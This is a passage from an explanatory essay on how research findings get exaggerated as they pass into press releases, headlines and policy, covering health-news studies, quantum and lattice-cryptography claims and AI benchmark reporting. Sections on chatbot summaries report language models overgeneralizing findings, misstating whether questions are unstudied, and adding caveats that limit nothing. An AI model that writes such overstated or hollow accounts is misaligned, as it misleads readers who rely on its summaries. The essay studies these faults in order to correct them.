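Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban outside help, since the doctors could have found the published answers online. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of what a generalist can work out alone, but not of how well doctors do in practice, where they can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The researchers also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent just under 12 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues discuss most of these limits near the end of their paper, and add that none of the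 patients was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there.

Testing the wider claim would take a trial with ordinary patients, which Nori and colleagues recommended as a next step. Such trials were rare. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a review by Chen and colleagues of 4,609 articles evaluating language models in clinical medicine up to September 2025. Only 19 were randomised trials that followed patients or doctors forward in time.

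### Where exaggeration starts

One case can't show where claims usually start to widen. The best evidence comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues at Cardiff University checked 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with 668 news stories, against the papers behind them.

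They looked for three kinds of exaggeration, and counted a statement only if it was stronger than anything in the paper:

- **Advice:** telling readers to change their behaviour when the paper gave no such advice, or gave it less directly.
- **Causal claims:** writing that wine causes cancer when the study found only that people who drink more wine have more cancer.
- **Conclusions about people:** presenting a study of mice or cells as if it were about humans. This is a widening of the problem class.

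Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the work on 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) then replicated it with 348 university releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Releases | Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio |
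|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| | Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| | Conclusions about people | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

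An odds ratio is easy to misquote. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims in the 2011 university releases, the odds that a news story exaggerated were 81/19, or about 4.3, when the release had exaggerated and 18/82, or about 0.22, when it hadn't. The odds ratio is therefore roughly 20, but 81% is only 4.5 times 18%, so "20 times as likely" would exaggerate the finding.

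The replication found the same pattern for causal claims and conclusions about people, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a reminder not to eat too much of it, the reminder counts as exaggeration under the coding rules.

The share of exaggeration that starts in the press release also depends on how many releases exaggerate, so high odds ratios alone don't show that most of it starts there. In the journal sample, 354 stories followed releases without exaggerated advice, and about a quarter of them (89) exaggerated it anyway. Only 57 stories followed releases with exaggerated advice, and about 26 of those exaggerated it too. More than three-quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice therefore followed a release that hadn't exaggerated it. In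 the 2011 university sample, a similar estimate suggests that about three-quarters of such stories followed a release that had. Anyone tracing a claim should therefore compare the release with the paper and the story with the release.

### Do caveats cost coverage?

Scientists and press officers may leave out caveats because they expect journalists to ignore a cautious release. Sumner and colleagues tested this in 2016 on their combined sample of 996 university and journal releases. Only about 15% of the relevant releases had a caveat. When a release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when the release had none. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%.

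The abstract of the 2016 paper gives odds ratios of 9.6 for advice and 9.5 for causal claims, but the results section gives 9.5 and 7.6. The percentages match the results section, so 7.6 is the safer figure for causal claims.

Caveats didn't appear to reduce coverage. Of the releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 63% led to at least one news story, compared with 47% of those without one. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% with and 56% without, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

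Exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage either. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, though the uncertainty in that comparison allows for an advantage of up to 22 percentage points. Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.04.

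All these studies observed releases that press offices had already written. A release with a caveat might also describe better research or come from a more experienced press officer, and either could affect how journalists report it. To isolate the effect of the wording, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*.

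The offices sent in 312 releases before publishing them. For some, chosen at random, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, or made both suggestions. For the rest, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers were free to refuse. The researchers then examined 2,257 news items without knowing which group each item's release was in.

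| What the news contained | Release got the relevant suggestion | Release did not | Release contained the wording | Release did not contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The first two columns of percentages compare the groups as the researchers randomised them. Only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came mainly from releases that got both suggestions. The last two columns show much larger differences, but those comparisons are observational, like the earlier studies, because they group releases by their final wording, which press officers partly chose.

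The randomised comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many press officers already wrote cautiously, and others turned suggestions down. Among releases about observational research, 91% of main claims were suitably cautious in the groups that got suggestions about claims, compared with 82% in the other groups. Adams and colleagues found no sign in either analysis that caution reduced coverage. The trial is therefore better evidence that press offices can be careful without losing coverage than that their care will reach readers. Even when a release contained a statement about cause and effect, four out of five news items left it out.

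Press releases have also improved. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that releases contained fewer causal overstatements after academics began studying health news. The share that presented non-human studies as human ones fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in the replication. It may have helped that many British universities promised, from 2014, to mention animals in press releases about animal research.

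These findings apply only loosely to speedups and AI scores. They come from health research at universities and journals, mostly in Britain, and the researchers collected nearly all their material before anyone used chatbots to write news. None of the studies covers a technology company announcing its own product. The studies also use the journal paper as the standard, so they don't measure exaggeration in the paper itself, such as an abstract that leaves out the conditions of a test.

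### "AI outperforms doctors"

Many retellings that broaden a claim contain no wrong number for a fact-checker to catch. "AI outperforms doctors" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or figure to limit it. It covers every AI system, doctor and kind of patient, and gives no date. "MAI-DxO outperformed 21 generalists on 56 hard cases" is only five words longer and keeps most of the limits on the finding.

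Scientists and the public read generics differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Participants rated on a five-point scale how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to everyone. Psychologists rated generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 points lower. A scientist who writes a generic may therefore wrongly expect readers to assume it has limits.

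Both chatbots tested in the same study interpreted generics more broadly than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. When asked which wording best reports a typical finding, only 6% of people chose the generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time.

Putting a conclusion in the past tense made people and chatbots, taken together, see it as narrower but very slightly more credible. Hedging with "might" or "the study suggests" made it seem narrower and less credible. Participants objected mainly to "might", which one said "doesn't need any study at all". Adding "might" to a claim also doesn't restore a missing baseline or problem class.

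Generic claims about AI are common in the research itself. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts evaluating language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. They used an AI model to classify 18,574 papers and corrected the estimate for the classifier's errors. Among the papers with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the test.

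Generic wording can make AI look worse as well as better. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and by then outdated model, without letting it search the web or reason at length. The researchers' abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Each step is understandable, but the newspaper's claim leaves out the model's name and settings. The study can't show whether a better model would also fail.

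### When a chatbot writes the summary

A reporter or policy analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a paper adds another retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action.

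One of the papers found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 rewrote this as a claim that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. This table gives the number of summaries of the same abstracts that did:

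| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested this way except Claude overgeneralize more. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, though those from the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts.

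The team also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts writing for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. The paper's abstract says the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain one, which confuses odds with probability, as readers of the press-release figures could also do. If half the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 83% of the AI summaries did, or 1.7 times as many.

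A broad conclusion can be correct, as with "Smoking causes cancer", a present-tense generic that the evidence supports. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary claimed no more than the original did, which is what someone who asks for a summary expects. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, so their rates don't describe current models.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a related fault in much stronger models, using 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, yet stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The gap between judgment and answer ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points across all six leading systems, which also overstated what related papers had established. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but had larger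 gaps.

The models did recognise most of their overstatements when Zyskind had them check the full papers separately. Building the answer from the model's own judgement and these checks raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of clear statements from 8% to 95%. Zyskind tested how models describe a field rather than how they summarise one paper, so the results can't show whether the problem Peters and Chin-Yee found has got better or worse. They do suggest that people who rely on an AI summary would benefit from giving the model the full paper and having it check each claim in a separate request.

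AI-written text can also contain caveats that don't actually limit the claim. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a study of how these models write up research, separately labels sentences that restrict a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming any. A tracer should mark the settings as missing even though such a sentence sounds careful.

### Incentives and approval

Sumner and colleagues attribute exaggeration in university releases mainly to self-promotion and competition among universities, combined with pressure on journalists to write more in less time. A strong release may help a university impress funders even if it gains no extra news coverage, but their study didn't measure that benefit.

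Companies also write for customers, job applicants and investors. King and Nori's post mentions that people use Microsoft's consumer products for over 50 million health-related sessions a day, and it ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. A listed company may also hope that a strong claim will raise its share price. But organizations can make broad claims without a financial stake. In the dispute over D-Wave's magnet simulations, D-Wave, a listed company, wrote that its result "stands", and the Simons Foundation, a charity, used the equally broad "overturns".

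News sites have to attract readers with the few words in a headline. Chatbots may also have learned to write in a way that appeals to readers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that the people who rate answers during training favour confident, widely useful ones over precise, hedged ones.

Scientists approve most university press releases, and a release that differs from the paper is sometimes clearer, since some papers are more cautious than their evidence requires. But Sumner and colleagues conclude that because scientists approve the releases, they bear most of the responsibility for exaggeration. In a preliminary survey, a number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated. Journals generally involve authors less, yet 21% of their releases exaggerated causal claims, compared with 33% of university releases. Journals and universities differ in other ways,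 so this doesn't show that authors make releases worse, but it is a reason not to treat their approval as a safeguard.

At Microsoft, the researchers' approval could hardly have helped, because King and Nori co-wrote both the post and the paper. A reporter would have learned little by asking whether the researchers stood by the post, and more by asking which setting reached 85% and what it cost per patient.

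## Use a narrow result in a policy decision

A reporter puts a claim at the top of a story, where researchers and rival reporters can attack it. In a policy document, the same claim is usually background for a recommendation, and readers argue about the recommendation. Suppose a strategy paper states that AI now outperforms doctors and cites a newspaper. A budget request cites the strategy paper, and a witness before a parliamentary committee cites the budget request. The witness has an official source, but someone would have to trace the claim back through three documents to find that the study used 56 hard cases and 21 generalists.

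Officials can't always wait for researchers to settle the general question. A reporter who doubts a claim can leave it out, but an official who does nothing has still made a decision. The official therefore has to check the scope of a result and also work out whether the decision depends on the broad claim.

### A 22-bit number and "military-grade" encryption

In 2024 researchers at Shanghai University used a D-Wave annealer to factor a 22-bit number, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring, so this was a small-scale attack on RSA. News stories that October described it as a threat to "military-grade" encryption.

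RSA keys in common use have 2,048 bits. That is 93 times as many as a 22-bit number has, but each extra bit doubles the range of possible numbers. A 22-bit number is smaller than 4.2 million, so the smaller of its two prime factors is below 2,048. Only 309 primes are that small, and a person with a pocket calculator could try them all in an afternoon. A 2,048-bit number has 617 digits, and the same method might require trying more than 10³⁰⁵ primes. Better methods exist for ordinary computers. In 2020 a team used one to factor an 829-bit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

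To use an annealer, researchers have to turn factoring into an energy problem. The simplest way is to give the machine the bits of two unknown factors, p and q, and set the energy to

E = (N − p × q)²

which is zero only when p and q multiply to N. Multiplying two 11-bit numbers involves 11 × 11 = 121 products of single bits. For two 1,024-bit numbers there are more than a million, while the D-Wave Advantage has about 5,000 qubits. Even a big enough chip might not help, because nobody can tell from one small success how the time to solution grows. By the same reasoning, the small size of the number doesn't prove that annealers will never factor large ones.

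"Military-grade" usually refers to AES, a standard cipher that doesn't depend on factoring. The Shanghai group had also studied smaller ciphers structured like AES, so readers could easily merge the two pieces of work into one alarming claim.

The good reason to replace RSA is Shor's algorithm, which could factor 2,048-bit numbers on a large, reliable quantum computer. Nobody has built such a computer, and an annealer can't run the algorithm. A briefing paper that cites the Shanghai result as grounds for replacing RSA would give a bad reason for a sound recommendation. A minister who later learns how small a 22-bit number is may then reject the recommendation along with the reason.

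### What Anthropic's lattice algorithm does

Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standards for it, including ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

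On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

The problem behind ML-KEM is to recover secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. If 3x + 5y is about 22 and 2x + 7y is about 24, it's easy to guess that x is 2 and y is 3. With hundreds of unknowns, the small errors make every known method impractical. Such a system needs a large table of coefficients (3, 5, 2 and 7 in this example). ML-KEM saves space by building its table from blocks of 256 × 256 numbers in which the first row determines all the others. The width of a block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k. Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure.

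The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early, explained the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed rank, it is

n^O(log n)

which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial. The O stands for an unstated multiplier. If that multiplier were 1, a degree of 256 would mean 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. Doubling the degree to 512 would raise this to 512⁹, or 2⁸¹. If the time grew exponentially with n instead, the same doubling would take 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

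An attack with 2⁶⁴ steps would be alarming, but this one needs far more because the real multiplier is much larger than 1 and grows with the rank. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which implies a multiplier of at least about 16 in the simplified formula. At the sizes in use, the new algorithm therefore needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of practical reach.

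ML-KEM and ML-DSA add security by raising the rank and keep the degree at 256, but the algorithm's advantage grows with the degree. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that standardised systems of this type use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, and that the attack needs far larger degrees to be useful.

None of this guarantees that the standards will stay safe. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, but CIRG mentions recent work by others that slightly improves how such attacks on structured lattices scale.

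### The headlines and the panel

A few hours before the papers came out, when he knew little more than a title, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He also explained that there was no imminent danger, because the attack needed a quantum computer and had enormous hidden computational overhead. After seeing the paper, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. It said that the computation required also grew exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve that part. A policy memo that quoted only his first statement would cite an eminent source for a claim he had since narrowed.

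The headline of the Associated Press story in ABC News, *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), continued "that protects the internet". That phrase is partly justified, because ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). "Theoretical" is a useful warning too, but readers can't tell from it whether the attack is ten years away or would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The headline also leaves out that the attack needs a quantum computer.

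The headline of Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, is milder, but it widens the problem class from structured lattices to post-quantum encryption. The research raises questions about structured lattices. CIRG saw the other papers as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices, and some post-quantum methods don't use lattices at all.

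Reassuring headlines left out details as well. The headline on Martin's story and that of Woollacott (2026), *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, both dropped the words "at present", which CIRG had used twice. The subheading of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) described the mathematics behind the two standards as only slightly weaker. That fits today's key sizes, but the change in scaling is large, and an official planning encryption for the next 30 years needs to know about both.

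### A second discovery in the same week

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. It wasn't clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research and concerned other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two matters were unrelated. People confused them partly because Anthropic was involved in both.

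| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Problems behind the new post-quantum standards | Some encryption now in use, which officials haven't named |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Officials haven't said |
| Public evidence | Four papers with computer-checked proofs | None |
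| Official view of the danger | NIST remains confident in its standards | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Effect on advice | Keep migrating and develop alternatives | Migrate sooner |

Taken alone, the lattice results are a reason to worry about the new encryption, but the unpublished weaknesses support moving off the old encryption faster. Someone who combined the two could conclude that AI had broken the post-quantum standards and that migration should stop, when every agency advised the opposite.

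Secrecy makes the second discovery hard to use in a policy paper. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected outsiders' statements. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, another common method, were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. These statements are good reasons for an official to request a briefing, but they aren't findings that can support a policy. The NSA told operators of classified systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but as Matishak and Martin point out, it didn't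 say that anyone had broken them.

Sceptics had the same problem. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This fairly described the public evidence on 3 December. But the agencies had kept the discoveries secret, so people could infer little about their seriousness from the lack of public evidence.

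### How NIST used the results

NIST's short statement of 3 December is an example of a government document using a speedup result as a premise. NIST (2026) first wrote that reports "from Anthropic and the NSA have highlighted the critical need" to use the best available cryptography. In the next sentence, it wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards. It then called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, because of rapid advances in quantum computing and "SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the NSA and its partner agencies used in their joint statement.

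The opening sentence cites two unlike reports in support of one conclusion. The NSA's warning is a reason to move away from older encryption, but Anthropic's published attack concerns the standards NIST wants people to adopt, so it gives no direct reason to adopt them faster. "Rapid advances" in AI is a general capability claim, and NIST didn't name the algorithms or problems AI had made progress on. Soghoian observes that NIST expressed confidence only about the research Anthropic had reported, and didn't seem to address the private disclosures.

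The main recommendation doesn't depend on any of this. Matishak and Martin report that President Trump signed an executive order in June requiring the most important systems to use post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, with all agencies finishing by 2035. Those deadlines were in place months before Anthropic's papers, so NIST could have made a good case for migrating without the sentence about Anthropic.

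According to Soghoian, NIST also announced that it would soon publish a faster schedule for retiring older encryption. How much earlier the deadlines should be depends on which methods have weaknesses, what an attack would cost and whether it needs a quantum computer. Nobody can determine from general progress in AI whether 2035 should become 2032 or 2028. Officials with classified briefings may have good reasons for whichever date they choose, but outsiders won't be able to check those reasons.

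The audience also changed. The NSA addressed its warning to people who run classified and military systems, while NIST addressed organisations in general. Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner and kept its existing timetable, which asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. A software company can replace its encryption more easily than a hospital can, so these dates can differ without anyone having misread the evidence.

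### A rule for deciding

An official who has to act on a narrow result can ask three questions:

1. What would have to be true for the policy to be right? Write down the weakest claim that would be enough.
2. How far does the result bear on that claim?
3. What would it cost to wait, and what would it cost to act and be wrong?

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple condition that answers the first question for post-quantum encryption. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption will take y years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in z years, there is a problem whenever

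x + y > z.

An organisation that will finish migrating in four years will send data under the old encryption until then. If that data must stay secret for ten years after it is sent, a quantum computer that arrives at any time in the next 14 years could expose some of it. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The policy is right if there is a serious chance of a large quantum computer within 14 years, even if nobody has broken the old encryption yet.

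The Shanghai result hardly bears on that chance. Anthropic's lattice results bear on whether the new encryption is better than the old. It still is, because, according to CIRG, a quantum computer could break today's older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The unpublished weaknesses could make z much smaller for some systems, which is a reason to move those systems first, once officials identify them.

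Rough arithmetic helps with the third question. Suppose migrating costs a ministry $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss if someone broke the old encryption. Migrating is worth the money if the chance of a break is above 10/200, or 5%. A ministry that puts the chance at 30% doesn't need to revise its plan when one headline raises its estimate to 40% and the next lowers it to 25%. A new result matters to this decision only if it could move the estimate past 5% or greatly change one of the costs.

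An earlier scare shows how stable such a policy can be. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely linked to lattice encryption. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon answered with a theorem that appeared to rule the approach out. Simon posted a revised version in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry haven't withdrawn their result. The site didn't change its advice on migration after the claim or after the reply.

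Acting wrongly also carries risks, mainly from haste. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys is a greater risk than the new attack. NIST's call for speed applies to organisations that haven't switched yet, so it doesn't conflict with Ryan's advice. The NSA's urgency surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

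That worry is a good reason to choose steps that work reasonably well whichever method fails. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If an unpublished weakness breaks the older half, ML-KEM still protects the data, and the older half still protects it if someone breaks ML-KEM. CIRG also recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly.

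One of CIRG's recommendations does depend on the lattice results. CIRG urges NIST to prioritise standards based on a wider range of mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic's algorithm raises a real doubt about the long-term security of structured lattices, which is enough to justify the recommendation even if AI hasn't cracked the internet's encryption.

### Two policies from one AI score

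The same questions apply to AI benchmarks. A ministry might read that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and an official might propose cutting its freelance budget by 40%. The cut would make sense only if the ministry's projects resembled those in the index and its staff had a cheap way to spot the failures. The ministry can't learn either from the score. It could spend three months testing the model, at little cost, on projects that freelancers have already finished. If it cut the budget first and the model did badly, its best freelancers might already have taken other work.

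A second official proposes collecting better data on freelancers' earnings and drawing up plans for retraining. That policy is justified if there is a serious chance that AI will soon do a large share of freelance work. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is strong evidence of such a chance, even though the index doesn't represent all freelance work. If progress stalls, the ministry will have paid for some statistics and a plan it didn't need. But by waiting for proof that AI can do freelance work in general, it may start collecting data after much of the income it wanted to track has disappeared.

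## Write the claim so that its limits travel with it

Few readers will look up a baseline or trace a claim back to its paper, so people who write about a result have to put its limits where readers will see them. Most of the rules they need already exist, but researchers wrote them mainly for research papers, and the worst overgeneralizations often appear in press releases and headlines.

### Rules from computer science

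In 1991 researchers were publishing large speedups on parallel supercomputers, which were then new. Bailey (1991) offered them mock advice in *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results*. He suggested that they compare their machine with old code on an obsolete one, time their own machine when nobody else was using it, and show a video if all else failed. He also suggested timing one fast inner routine and presenting the figure as the speed of the whole program, a mistake that can be seen from Amdahl's law.

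Eighteen years later, *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) proposed nine serious guidelines and gave examples from published papers. One graph appeared to show a parallel computer beating an older machine at nearly every problem size. The researchers had data for only six sizes, and the older machine was faster at five of them, by a factor of 31 at the smallest. The parallel computer was six times faster at the largest, but the older machine's time for that size was an estimate.

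Bailey wanted abstracts, graphs and tables that wouldn't mislead someone who saw nothing else. If an abstract makes a performance claim, it should include the important qualifications too. He also wanted researchers to report only speeds they had measured. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most claims that a quantum computer has done something no ordinary computer could, because nobody can time a calculation that would take a million years. A workable version would allow an estimate if the word "estimated" and the name of the method appear next to it.

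In a 2024 paper whose title she adapted from Bailey's, McGeoch set out four principles for quantum computing. Researchers shouldn't claim better performance without giving run times, report tuned results without giving the time spent on tuning, or claim speedups that involve imaginary machines, such as a much larger future chip. If they pick favourable tests, they should explain the choice and limit their conclusions to match.

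One of McGeoch's examples is a company that claimed its quantum solver outperformed a D-Wave annealer because it was more likely to find the best answer. The company took the annealer's results from someone else's study, and apparently misread 1.3 million samples and 22 minutes as the effort needed for each problem. According to D-Wave, the annealer needed about 500 samples and half a second, and recalculating with 500 samples reversed the result. McGeoch used to work for D-Wave, so she isn't a neutral judge of this case. But she doesn't think researchers who make such claims mean to fool anyone. Physicists often use "performance" to mean how closely a machine's output matches that of a perfect one, while customers expect it to include speed.

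McGeoch also co-wrote the 2013 comparison behind the 3,600-times figure, and that paper already followed most of the advice she later gave. The opening of Amherst College's press release still left out the comparison's limits, so careful wording in a paper is not enough unless the release keeps it.

### Evidence that a rival can check

Even a precise claim is of limited use if nobody can check it. *When "A Beats B" Needs Evidence* (Ye, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 455 comparative claims from 119 papers on quantum software published between 2020 and 2024. For each claim, the researchers tried to fill in a card with the problem, the two methods, the measure and the direction of the result. They then searched the original paper and its data for results from both methods under the same settings.

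Only eight of the 455 claims came with enough evidence for a direct check. Two held up, two didn't and four were unclear. The other 447 may still have had evidence. In 280 cases the paper's wording didn't supply everything the card needed, and some of the rest weren't simple comparisons. The team could plan a check for 79 simple comparisons, but only eight of those, about one in ten, had everything the check required.

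The verdicts have limits too. One paper claimed that Qiskit, a program that prepares circuits for quantum computers, "as a whole" needed fewer two-qubit operations than three rivals. Ye and colleagues compared Qiskit with one of those rivals, Tket, 80 times. Qiskit needed more operations in 62 comparisons and tied in the other 18. But they used only four circuits, on a layout of four qubits in a line, so a headline saying that Tket is better than Qiskit would leave out the kind of problem tested.

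*A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for claiming that a quantum computer has overtaken ordinary ones. Someone must be able to validate the answer, and the quantum machine must be more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than ordinary computers alone. Lanes and colleagues, who work at the quantum computer makers IBM and Pasqal, want researchers to treat each claim as a hypothesis for others to try to refute, and to stay cautious until it has been tested fairly against the best classical methods. They recommend choosing test problems with experts in classical computing, publishing methods and data in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and keeping open leaderboards. If such experts had been consulted on the 2013 test, it could have included the fast code from Troyer's group.

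In his section of *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (Kapit, Love and colleagues, 2025), the physicist Peter Love proposes bringing in rivals even earlier. He points out that a quantum team has little motive to work hard on a classical method that would disprove its own claim. He suggests that the team publish the exact calculation, its quantum algorithm and its planned implementation before running the experiment, so that classical teams can attempt the same calculation. If one of them solved it quickly, the quantum team could choose a harder target before starting work on the experiment. The surviving targets would accumulate into a public collection of hard problems.

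D-Wave's researchers listed conditions for a successful reply to their magnet experiment in the same preprint that announced the result. If they had registered the four layouts first, another group might have simulated the diamond lattices before D-Wave made any claim about them. But classical teams may not bother with a target until someone claims to have reached it.

To address the problem of motivation, Love proposes competitions, or a market in securities that each pay $1 if anyone solves a particular problem by a set date. If the price were 20 cents, a researcher with a good algorithm could buy 1,000 securities for $200, solve the problem and collect $1,000. The market would need a trusted source of problems, because otherwise someone could build a problem around an answer they already knew and profit from it.

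### Standards for AI evaluations

Guidance on reporting AI scores is newer and mostly voluntary. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, reports that under the draft, evaluators should state their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what they tested.

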